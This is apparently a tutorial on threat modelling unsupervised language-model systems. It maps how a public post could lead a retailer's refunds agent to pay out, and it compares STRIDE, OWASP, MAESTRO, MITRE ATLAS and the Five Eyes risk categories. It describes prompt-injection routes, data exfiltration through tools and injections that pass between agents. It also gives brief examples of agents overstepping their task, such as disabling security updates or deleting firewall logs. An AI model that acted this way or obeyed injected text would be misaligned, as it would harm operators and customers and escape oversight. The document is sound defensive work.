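# Threat modelling for language-model systems that post, chat and act without human review

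## What an unsupervised language-model deployment is, and what a threat model is for

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many organisations now connect these models directly to the outside world, for example to publish social media posts, answer customers or operate business software. A deployment is unsupervised when its outputs or actions take effect before anyone has reviewed them. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for it. A threat model is the operator's written account of what the system can do, what can go wrong, what the operator will do about it, and how someone will check.

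Threat modelling comes from software security, where the usual worry is an intruder. For language models it has to cover more than intruders, because a chat system that promises a customer a refund the shop does not offer has failed, whether or not anybody tricked it.

### How a deployed model works

On its own, a model can only produce text. Ordinary software around it, often called the harness, assembles the model's input and acts on its output. The input usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. These might set the tone, describe the returns policy and forbid legal advice. The user's message follows. Many systems also retrieve passages close in meaning to the user's question from a collection of documents and add the best matches to the input, so that the answer can draw on information beyond the model's training, such as this month's prices.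 Some also add notes from earlier conversations, called memory.

A tool is a function the model can call, such as a search, a database query, a refund or an e-mail. The model calls a tool by emitting a request that names it and fills in its arguments. The harness, not the model, runs the request and adds the result to the input, and the model then produces its next output from the longer text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent by this cycle in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writing that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

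Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The harness combines the system prompt, the complaint and a retrieved passage on damaged goods, and sends them to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the harness queries the database and adds the record to the model's input. On the second pass the model outputs a refund request, which the payment system carries out, and on the third it outputs a reply to the customer. The loop ends when the task is complete, when it reaches a limit on steps or spending, or when the model outputs a refusal to continue.

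By the last pass, the operator's instructions, a stranger's complaint and a database record are all in one stretch of text. Some of that text is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered. A trust boundary is any point where content or requests pass between parties with different rights. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, places one trust boundary where outside material enters the input and another where the model's output reaches software that will execute it. The survey treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, so every request it makes needs checking before anything runs. This is the right starting point for a threat model because it does not depend on the model behaving well.

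### Three kinds of deployment

A posting account is a social media account whose posts or replies a language model writes and publishes. Few outsiders can influence an account that only posts on a schedule, but anyone on the platform can write to one that answers replies. The public sees the output immediately, under the operator's name, and deleting a post does not remove copies people have made. Such an account may not change any records in the operator's own systems, in which case the harm it can do comes from what people read.

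Customer chat is a language-model system that answers members of the public on the operator's behalf. Any customer can give it input, and so can anyone who edits the help pages it retrieves. Normally only one person sees each answer, so a false statement is less likely to be corrected than one in a public post. It can stand for weeks while the customer acts on it and the operator remains unaware. The output most directly affects what the customer does, such as buying, cancelling or missing a deadline.

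An API-connected agent is a language model that chooses and makes calls to other software, in a loop, to complete a task. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The agent may have no user in the ordinary sense. If an incoming invoice triggers it, anyone who can send an invoice can send it text. Often no person sees the output, because it goes to a payment system or a customer database and takes effect there. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls the range of actions open to an agent its action-space. Under IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that range depends on the agent's tools and their permissions, particularly whether the agent can only read from a system or also write to it.

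Real systems mix these kinds; the chat system that refunded the broken parcel was also an agent. A product's label therefore matters less than its reach, which means everything the system can read or change, directly or through other systems that act on its output. A chat system with no tools still has some reach if another program scans its transcripts and opens cancellation requests from them.

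### Degrees of supervision

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. For agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels and named each after the user's part in the work: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. (Their operator is the person directing the agent, not the organisation that deploys it.) IMDA uses four. For a threat model the simplest division turns on when a person looks:

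1. Review before each action. A person approves every post, reply or call.
2. Review of some actions. The system acts alone except in cases the operator has picked out, such as payments above a set amount.
3. Review afterwards. Everything takes effect at once, and a person later reads logs or a sample.
4. No review, unless somebody complains.

IMDA combines the last two degrees into one, an agent that a human observes and may audit. They should be separated because an operator who reads yesterday's transcripts can apologise, reverse payments and correct the system prompt, while an operator who reads nothing learns of a fault from someone outside. "Unsupervised" covers both, as well as anything that goes unreviewed under the second degree. One deployment can have different degrees of supervision for different actions.

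The operator decides how much supervision to keep, and the model's capability does not determine that choice. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but has only a calculator as a tool. It has a great deal of autonomy but can do very little. A far more capable agent may have to ask for approval before every step. Even then, the supervision may be nominal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its post *Trustworthy agents* that users sometimes tune out approval requests when a task brings dozens of them.

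Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, new users let the agent take every action without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work.

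These numbers are less reassuring about unsupervised deployments than they seem. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, and customer service made up a few per cent at most. Claude did the classifying, and the data end in early 2026. Irreversible actions are rare in the sample, but Anthropic's example of one is an e-mail to a customer, and posting accounts and customer chats do almost nothing except send messages to people outside the organisation. Interruption also works only if someone is watching the screen.

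Operators give up prior review mainly because of volume. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. But volume also increases the harm that faults can do without review. When a person approves each reply, a bad draft wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Without that person, the number of bad replies that reach customers is roughly the number sent per hour, times the share that are faulty, times the hours until someone notices. If a chat system sends 300 replies an hour with a fault in one of every 200, a problem that begins in the evening and is noticed twelve hours later produces 18 bad replies. If the fault is instead a wrong line about returns in the system prompt, and a tenth of customers ask about returns, the same night produces 360 bad replies, all wrong in the same way, which seldom happens with a team of human clerks.

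Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns that a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment. That implies billions of interactions a day. Few operators will ever see that many, but the same calculation applies to smaller deployments, with the expected number of occurrences falling in proportion to the number of interactions.

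### Actions that nobody wrote down

A reader can learn what a conventional refund program can do from its code. A programmer wrote one branch for orders less than thirty days old and another for the rest. A model with a refund tool chooses its actions at run time, based on the text it is given. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The expenses system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent, which has no record of the cap, offers to fetch the company's expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. This step is sensible, but no programmer scripted it, and an agent with the same freedom can also take foolish steps.

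The analyst also can't simply list everything the system might do. An agent with six tools and a limit of five calls per task can make those calls in 9,330 different sequences, not counting differences in the arguments. Microsoft says that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so one successful test is weak evidence that later runs will succeed.

The analyst can list the tools, and ordinary software still carries out every call. A deterministic limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. If the refund function rejects any amount above £50, no conversation will produce a single refund of £60, but one may produce two refunds of £30 unless the function also keeps a running total. Much of the work on a threat model is finding such gaps by asking what the tools permit rather than what the designers intended.

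An outsider can exploit this freedom through prompt injection, which is content that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads rather than from the user. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system will approve it. Nobody can promise to prevent prompt injection entirely, because a model handles instructions and data as one stream of tokens.

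A confused deputy is a privileged component that is induced to use its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for some optional output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

The people in charge in Hardy's story also made an ordinary mistake. The code that wrote the optional output was correct when its programmer finished it. Hardy observes that it became wrong when staff later gave the compiler the wider permission for an unrelated purpose, to collect usage statistics. An operator makes the same kind of change when they add a refund tool to a chat that has run safely for months.

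A threat model that begins by listing attackers will miss the many failures that don't involve one. A model might give a customer a false delivery date, which the customer then plans around. An employee might paste last year's policy into the system prompt. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance by the cyber agencies of five countries, gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a server's uptime and may disable security updates to avoid restarts. Microsoft, discussing a list of agent risks from the software-security community OWASP, notes that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

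### The four questions

The most widely used outline for threat modelling avoids that trap by its wording. Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, arrived at it through revisions between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives the questions as:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
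4. Did we do a good job?

The answer to the first question is usually a diagram, though Shostack does not insist on any particular sort. He prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to analyse everything that already exists, when changes are easiest in the part being built now. The word "we" also matters, because an operator typically rents its model from a vendor and cannot retrain it. The operator can change the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the tools and their permissions, so its diagram should show those in detail. The diagram should also show the system as it runs today, which may differ a good deal from the design document.

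The Threat Modeling Manifesto, by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. On a strict reading, this excludes a false promise to a customer, which breaches neither. The question "What can go wrong?" replaced more technical wording about threats, partly to stop arguments over what counts as one. It suits language models well because it covers false promises, and because a service manager who knows which promises cost money can help answer it.

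Shostack lists four responses to the third question: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. For the chat that can pay refunds, the operator could cap the amount, remove the tool, accept the occasional wrong payment, or transfer part of the loss to an insurer. Residual risk is whatever remains once the chosen limits are in place. Microsoft claims that traditional threat modelling assumes risks can be fully mitigated and that AI breaks this assumption. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Shostack's list, which includes accepting a risk. The difference with language models is that any system that reads untrusted content has some residual risk from the start, and the operator has to decide whether it can bear that risk. David C advises that if it cannot, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

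The last question covers both the effectiveness and the efficiency of the work. The Threat Modeling Manifesto softens it to "a good enough job", which helps beginners to finish. Shostack objects that "good enough" is hard to define and that the softer wording draws attention away from the long run. His objection is strong for an unsupervised deployment, because the system keeps changing after the first analysis as the vendor replaces the model, a colleague rewrites a help page or somebody connects another tool. He suggests checking whether problems in tests and incident reports become fewer or milder over time. This requires incident reports, so if only the affected customer sees a chat's mistakes, the operator has to arrange for somebody to find them.

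## Mapping what the system can read, reach and do

The answer to Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", should be specific enough for a colleague to check line by line. For a language-model deployment, the answer is an inventory of everything the system reads, stores and can change, plus a graph that links entries wherever one can influence another. The inventory takes most of the work, but the surprises tend to come from the graph, because people who know one system well often know little about the system next to it.

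### An invented retailer

Consider a retailer, invented for illustration, with three systems that act before anyone reviews their output:

- A posting account publishes 300 replies a day on social media.
- A website chat holds 2,000 conversations a day. It reads order records and can e-mail transcripts.
- A refunds agent handles 400 refund requests a day. It reads the ticket queue and the order database, sends e-mail, and issues refunds of up to €500.

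A ticket is a record of a customer's problem that waits in a queue until someone deals with it. The chat and the posting account can both open tickets, and the refunds agent works through them.

### The inventory

The analyst fills in six lists for each system, in this order:

1. Every input, and who can write to it.
2. Every data store the system can read.
3. Every tool, with its credential, its scope, its spending limit and whether anyone can undo what it does.
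4. Every place the output goes.
5. Everything the system keeps between sessions.
6. Every other system, agent or person that acts on the output.

Tools that fetch information belong on the first list as well as the third. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) divides an agent's tools into trusted retrieval, untrusted retrieval and action. In an e-mail program, the contacts list is trusted because the program manages it, while incoming messages are untrusted because strangers write them. But a single tool can return both sorts of content. The retailer's order database holds both prices that its own software wrote and delivery notes that customers typed, so the inventory should give an author for each field rather than one for the whole database. It should also name employees as authors, such as the person who edits the returns policy.

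For data stores, the analyst records what the system's credential can read, which is often more than the task needs. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and its partner agencies gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. The retailer's chat can read only one customer's orders at a time if the website passes the signed-in customer's identity to the database and the database filters by it. If the model instead supplies an order number and the database returns whatever matches, the chat can read every order the shop has taken. Document collections need the same check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that retrieval without access control can bring up documents the user has no right to see.

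One number is rarely enough to describe a tool's spending limit. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks an agent's calls before they run. Its operator can limit an authorisation by amount per call, cumulative amount, number of uses and expiry date. The retailer limits only the amount per call. It usually receives 400 requests a day, but no software caps that number. If each request led to one refund at the limit, the agent would pay out €200,000 in a day, and more requests would raise that total.

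A separate column should show whether anyone can undo each action. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) includes commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish among those with irreversible effects. The retailer can close a ticket opened by mistake but cannot recall an e-mail. A refund falls in between, because the retailer can ask for the money back but may not get it.

The system's output goes to more places than the customer's screen. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry information out, whether it calls an API, loads an image or gives the user a link to click. The arguments of a tool call are also output, because whoever runs the tool receives them. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the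 resulting tool calls contained personal data that the tool did not need, and 36% to 76% still did when the models were given explicit privacy instructions. Those models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are well behind current ones, so the percentages may no longer hold. But the payment company still receives whatever the refunds agent writes in a free-text field, so it belongs on the list.

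Memory includes anything that one session writes and a later one reads, such as a ticket, even if the system has no memory feature. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which adapts information-flow tracking to agents, lists delayed reuse across sessions as one way untrusted input spreads. Jin and colleagues also describe a privacy risk, in which sensitive details from one task turn up in another. For anything that outlasts a session, the analyst should note who can cause a write and which later sessions will read it.

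For the retailer, the lists condense to this:

| | Posting account | Website chat | Refunds agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (and writers) | Public posts (anyone) | Messages (any visitor); order records (shop software, customers) | Tickets (chat, posting account); order database (shop software, customers) |
| Tools | Publish a reply; open a ticket | Look up an order; e-mail a transcript; open a ticket | Look up an order; send e-mail; issue a refund |
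| Limit in software | None recorded | None recorded | €500 per refund |
| Hard to undo | Published replies | Answers and e-mails | E-mails and refunds |
| Outlasts the session | Replies, tickets | Transcripts, tickets | E-mails, refund records |
| Acts on the output | The public; the refunds agent | The customer; the refunds agent | E-mail recipients; the payment company |

### Drawing the graph

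Each entry becomes a point in a graph, and an arrow between two points means that content at the first can influence the second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw a similar graph for attacks, labelling each arrow with the technique and the conditions it needs, and marking where a defence could interrupt it. Their graph has no loops, but an operator's graph usually will, since an e-mail from the refunds agent may prompt a customer to write to the chat again.

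Influence is a deliberately broader idea than instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates two problems with untrusted data. An agent may mistake a stranger's text for a command from its user. It may also correctly treat the text as data and still reach a bad decision, because it has to read the data to decide anything. A ticket that falsely reports a smashed parcel contains no command, but it may well lead the agent to issue a refund. The broader meaning also lets the same graph cover ordinary errors, because an outdated returns page influences answers by the same route as a malicious one.

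Arrows that pass through the model are hard to trace. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) reports that two established program-analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, treat a model's reply as opaque and so lose track of any data that flows through it. Searching for copied text is also unreliable because, as *Ghost in the Agent* observes, agents routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate what they read. The safest default is to draw an arrow from everything in the model's input to every tool the model can call in that session, and to remove an arrow only after naming the software that blocks it.

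*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets a strict standard for such software, based on an old security principle. Every sensitive operation must pass through an enforcement point independent of the program being constrained, which here is the model. By that standard, neither a sentence in the system prompt nor a filter that catches most attacks justifies removing an arrow from the map. Willison remarks that the 95% catch rate often claimed for such filters would be a failing grade in web security.

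### Searching it

The search looks for paths from untrusted inputs to consequential actions. An action is consequential if it spends money, discloses personal data, changes a record that others rely on, or tells someone outside the organisation something they may act on. In symbols, let *V* be the points and *E* the arrows. Let *U* be the untrusted inputs, *A* the consequential actions and *C* the arrows that a deterministic limit closes. The analyst wants every pair (*u*, *a*), with *u* in *U* and *a* in *A*, for which a path runs from *u* to *a* using only arrows in *E* \ *C*. The procedure is a standard one that programmers call breadth-first search:

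1. Mark one untrusted input as reached.
2. Follow every open arrow that leaves it, and mark the points at the far ends.
3. Do the same from each newly marked point, skipping any that already have a mark, so that a loop cannot trap the search.
4. When nothing new turns up, write down each consequential action among the marked points and the path that led to it.
5. Clear the marks and start again from the next input.

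A person can do this on paper for a dozen points. The search finds one path to each action, so after closing a path the analyst should search again for others. Starting from the pages that employees write shows where an honest mistake could end up.

Recording only that an input reaches an operation leaves out how the input can affect it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which describes a program for analysing agents' code, notes that an input may influence a sensitive operation directly, that program code may disconnect the two, or that validation and authorisation may constrain the operation. A refund can involve all three. The ticket directly influences whether the agent pays. The €500 cap limits the amount, but the ticket can still trigger a refund. If the payment software always returns money to the card that paid, the ticket's text can't change who receives it, so a stranger who causes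 a refund still can't collect it.

The best evidence for analysing whole paths, from external entry points to critical operations, comes from programming agents. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for these paths in a graph of the agent's source code, known weaknesses and existing safeguards. It then tests each path with the agent's own safeguards in place. Across five open-source programming agents, the tool produced 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, a ratio of about 63%. On a sixth program, Langflow, it found 11 vulnerabilities, while a tool that only inspects code produced no confirmed ones.

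The remaining 37%, roughly, show that a path in the graph is a reason to test rather than proof of a vulnerability. The ratio also leaves out any paths the graph missed, which should worry an operator most. Not every operator would want a map this detailed. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) traced 1,566 call paths in the code of 11 agents, about 142 per agent. An operator that rents its software can map each tool as a single point with little loss, as long as the map includes each tool's permissions.

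### How a public post reaches a refund

Start the retailer's search at public posts. The first round marks the posting account, which reads them. The second marks the published reply and the ticket queue, because the account can open tickets. The third marks the refunds agent, which reads the queue, and the fourth marks that agent's e-mails and refunds. The whole path is:

public post → posting account → ticket → refunds agent → refund of up to €500

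The posting account has no refund tool and cannot look up an order, but anyone who can write to it can influence a refund. The only software limit between their message and the refund is the €500 cap.

Each team could describe its own system accurately and still miss this. The posting team would say that its account has no access to money, and the refunds team would say that its agent accepts requests only from the company's own systems. Both would be right, but the ticket carries a stranger's words across a trust boundary in an internal record. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found that injections passed from agent to agent at a 31% success rate. Perimeter filters don't catch these injections because they inspect only what comes in from outside, and the injections travel through internal messages. The rate is specific to that study's attacks and systems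 and should not be used as an estimate for the retailer.

This path can lead to a mistaken refund even without an attacker. For example, a customer might joke in public that the shop owes her a refund for a rainy summer. The model running the shop's account misclassifies the joke as a complaint and opens a ticket. The refunds agent then finds a recent order under the same name and issues a refund.

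*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking, for each path, "what authority can untrusted content cause to be exercised" and whether that authority is bounded and attributable. A public post can cause the refunds agent to use its authority to pay. Software limits each payment but not the number of payments, and nobody can trace a payment to the post that prompted it unless the ticket keeps a link to that post. The refunds agent is therefore a confused deputy, since the payment software receives only the agent's valid credential.

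A message to the chat can reach four consequential actions: the chat's answer, a transcript e-mail, an e-mail from the refunds agent, and a refund. A customer's delivery note in the order database can reach the same four, because both the chat and the refunds agent read it. A public post can reach three (a published reply, an e-mail and a refund), so the retailer has eleven pairs of input and action to examine.

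The transcript e-mail is easy to overlook because it combines two routine actions, reading an order and e-mailing a transcript. The retailer's chat is allowed to do both, so it can send a customer's address and purchases to any e-mail address supplied in the conversation, unless software fixes the recipient. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a maintenance agent reads a value from a local file and publishes it in a domain-name record, as instructed. Neither step looks wrong, but the value is the server's credential. They conclude that permission to read a value does not imply permission to transmit it.

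### Two quick tests

Two published rules give a quicker first assessment than a full search. The older is the lethal trifecta, which Willison set out in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. A system with all three can leak data because models follow instructions anywhere in their input, so untrusted content can instruct the system to fetch private data and send it out.

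Willison is particularly concerned about people who combine tools from different suppliers, because no single vendor can then protect them. But even one connector can give an attacker enough access to steal private data. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, including any filed by an attacker, access private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule from Google's Chromium browser project. It holds that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

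- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in the same session should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's examples show how an agent can give up one property. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's details, so it asks the user to confirm every booking. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A programming agent that changes internal systems reads only material whose authors the company can identify.

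The main difference between the tests lies in [C]. The trifecta is about data leaving, whereas Meta's third property also covers changes such as deleting a record or paying a refund. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomed that addition, since his own test covers only theft of data. Applied to the retailer, the tests give these results:

| System | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Communicates or changes state | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
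|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting account | Yes | No | Yes | Incomplete | Passes |
| Website chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete | Fails |
| Refunds agent, if tickets count as untrusted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete | Fails |
| Refunds agent, if tickets count as internal | No | Yes | Yes | Incomplete | Passes |

The chat fails, so under Meta's rule it should not run unsupervised in its present form. The last two rows both describe the refunds agent, which passes or fails depending on who the analyst believes writes the tickets. If the analyst wrongly believes the tickets are internal, the posting account and the refunds agent both pass, although the path between them has all three properties. The phrase "within a session" makes this mistake easier to make, because the account's session has ended by the time the refunds agent reads the ticket. Meta also advises developers to focus on breaking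 the chain from [A] through [B] to [C]. An operator can follow that advice by applying the test to each path in the graph as well as to each system.

Passing these tests is less informative than failing them. Soon after praising the Rule of Two, Willison added that its diagram wrongly marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, since that combination can do harm without any private data. The posting account has both properties, so a stranger could get it to publish an insult or a false product warning under the retailer's name, even though it passes both tests.

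Neither test catches false statements, whether or not someone provokes them. If the chat tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat when the policy allows 30, the harm involves no private data and no hostile input. A scheduled account that reads only staff briefs has just one of the properties, the ability to publish, but a wrong price in a brief still goes out to everyone. Meta acknowledges most of this. It lists agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges and misinformation in an agent's response among the problems its rule does not address. The tests also ignore scale, so a refunds agent with a limit of €5 would get the same result as one with a limit of €500.

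### How maps go wrong

A forgotten credential can leave an input off the map. Suppose the retailer's developers gave the refunds agent a mailbox key so that it could send e-mail, and the key also allows reading. The inventory lists e-mail as an output, but if the agent's tools use the read permission, the mailbox is also an input, and anyone who knows the address can write to it. If several agents share a key, the payment company's log cannot show which agent made a call. Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends a separate identity for each agent and a registry that the operator regularly reconciles against the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any key that isn't in the registry. An analyst can begin by asking the mail provider and the payment company for lists of live keys, since developers may not remember one they made for a trial.

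An agent can also inherit permissions. Administrators commonly assign rights to a role, and every account with that role receives them. If the agent shares a role with an employee, a right added for that employee also goes to the agent, much as Hardy's compiler gained access to the billing file. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets and relies on authorisation decisions made at start-up. An intruder compromises its scheduling component, calls account functions that should need a fresh check, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A map that lists only deliberately granted permissions would not show either of these steps.

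Other gaps come from integrations that nobody at the retailer chose. Jin and colleagues' table of threats includes plugins and sub-agents that let an agent do more than the user expected. An update that turned on link previews in the chat window would add outgoing web requests to a system whose inventory lists none. The analyst should therefore read the list of tools that the harness actually sends to the model. Even that list is incomplete, because a tool may do things outside the boundary that the operator monitors.

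An agent's actual access can still differ from its documented access. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn in their guidance that when a list of permitted resources or commands is incomplete or out of date, an agent may gain access that nobody intended. Testers can check for this by using the agent's own credentials, in a test copy of the system, to attempt actions that should fail. For the retailer, these include refunding €501, refunding an order a second time, looking up another customer's order, and sending a transcript to an address that is not on the account. Testers also need to check the agent's isolation, because supposedly isolated agents have reached live systems.

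The inventory should show the tested result and its date beside the documented result. Where the two differ, the analyst puts the tested result on the graph and searches again from every input. If nobody has tested a limit, the analyst leaves its arrow open.

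## Choosing a method for finding threats

The retailer's map shows that a public post can lead to a refund, but not whether the cause would be a thief, a joke or a misreading. The team has to find those causes to answer Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?" Teams that work from memory tend to list the attacks they have read about. With a published method, they work through a fixed set of questions instead. The methods differ mainly in which causes they leave out.

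### Six sources of harm

Whatever the method, the team should consider six sources of harm at each point on the map. For the retailer, they might look like this:

1. An outside attacker files a false complaint to obtain a refund.
2. An ordinary customer makes a joke or gives the wrong order number.
3. An insider changes a prompt or a setting, by mistake or on purpose.
4. A supplier replaces the model or alters a tool.
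5. Another agent passes on a mistake, such as a ticket that the posting account should never have opened.
6. The model gives a wrong answer or goes beyond its task, although everything it read was correct.

A search that starts from untrusted inputs covers threats from attackers and customers. Insiders and suppliers can introduce threats through the system prompt, the permissions, the model and the tools, so the team should search from those points too. The model's own errors can begin wherever it produces output.

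Insiders deserve more attention than they usually get, because an agent may not check whether the person making a request is authorised to make it. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to every file on a company's devices. An employee from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs. Harm from suppliers can be just as hard to notice. The agencies warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

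### What each method makes a team ask

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is the oldest of the common methods. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The team asks how each of the six could happen in each component or data flow. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, calls STRIDE a good starting point but finds it lacks categories for poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents.

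OWASP, the software-security foundation, publishes two ranked lists of risks. The newer is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) released on 3 August. Its entries, in order, are:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (runaway use or cost)
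7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of the system prompt and similar material)
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search that retrieves documents)
10. Improper output handling (other software using the model's output without checking it)

The team checks its system for each weakness on the list. It should record the edition year beside any entry number it cites, because the numbering can change between editions. For example, number 6 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition (Respan, 2026).

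OWASP (2025) published the other list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December of that year, with input from more than 100 specialists. It covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Respan explains that OWASP's LLM list applies while the model is a component in an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep memory and cause effects elsewhere. A threat model for the retailer's refunds agent needs both lists.

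MAESTRO, which Huang proposed on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The team asks what could fail in each layer and how one layer could affect another. The method is useful to an organisation that runs its own servers and builds its own frameworks, but the retailer rents most of those layers. Some of Huang's threats, such as false reviews in a marketplace for agents, also have little to do with paying refunds.

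MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A team using it works through an attack step by step, asking which technique the attacker might use next. This helps testers choose what to try and monitoring staff decide what to look for, but ATLAS offers little on honest mistakes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend ATLAS and OWASP's lists for threat modelling, but caution that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 LLM list focus on model vulnerabilities and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's agentic list covers some of those attacks.

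The same agencies offer categories of their own in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its authors are the cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. They divide the risks of agents into five groups:

- Privilege: the agent holds more rights than it needs, or someone else gains the use of them.
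- Design and configuration: the operator sets up components, permissions or isolation badly.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it.
- Structure: connected agents and tools spread each other's failures.
- Accountability: nobody can establish what caused an action.

The last group is easy to neglect because it does no damage on its own. In the agencies' example, several agents together approve an incorrect payment. Each agent handles only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so the organisation cannot tell which component to fix. The guidance is also more cautious than the other methods about deploying agents at all, since it recommends them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The retailer would have to argue that refunds of up to €500 are low-risk and non-sensitive.

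For the refund call, these five catalogues would lead the team to questions such as:

| Method | A question about the refund call |
|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | Does the agent have functions or permissions that refunds do not require? |
| OWASP agentic list | Could a ticket redirect the agent from its task? |
| MAESTRO | Which layer enforces the €500 limit, and could a fault in another layer get round it? |
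| MITRE ATLAS | Which known techniques could an attacker use through the ticket queue, and what traces would they leave? |
| Five Eyes categories | If a refund is wrong, can the retailer show which system caused it? |

### STRIDE and the refund call

Suppose the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a short written reason. The payment software checks the agent's key, confirms that the amount is no more than €500, and pays. Working through the six letters, the team might write:

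| Category | What could go wrong with the refund call |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program uses a copied key and passes for the agent, or a stranger files a ticket in a customer's name. |
| Tampering | Someone alters the order record or the ticket on which the agent relies. |
| Repudiation | A customer denies asking for the refund, and the payment log shows only the agent's key. |
| Information disclosure | The agent puts a customer's health problem in the written reason, and the payment company receives it. |
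| Denial of service | A flood of false tickets holds up genuine refunds. |
| Elevation of privilege | A member of the public, who has no right to issue refunds, gets the agent to issue one. |

This is a useful result for an hour's work. The entry on elevation of privilege describes the confused deputy from the retailer's map, and the entry on repudiation points to information missing from the tickets.

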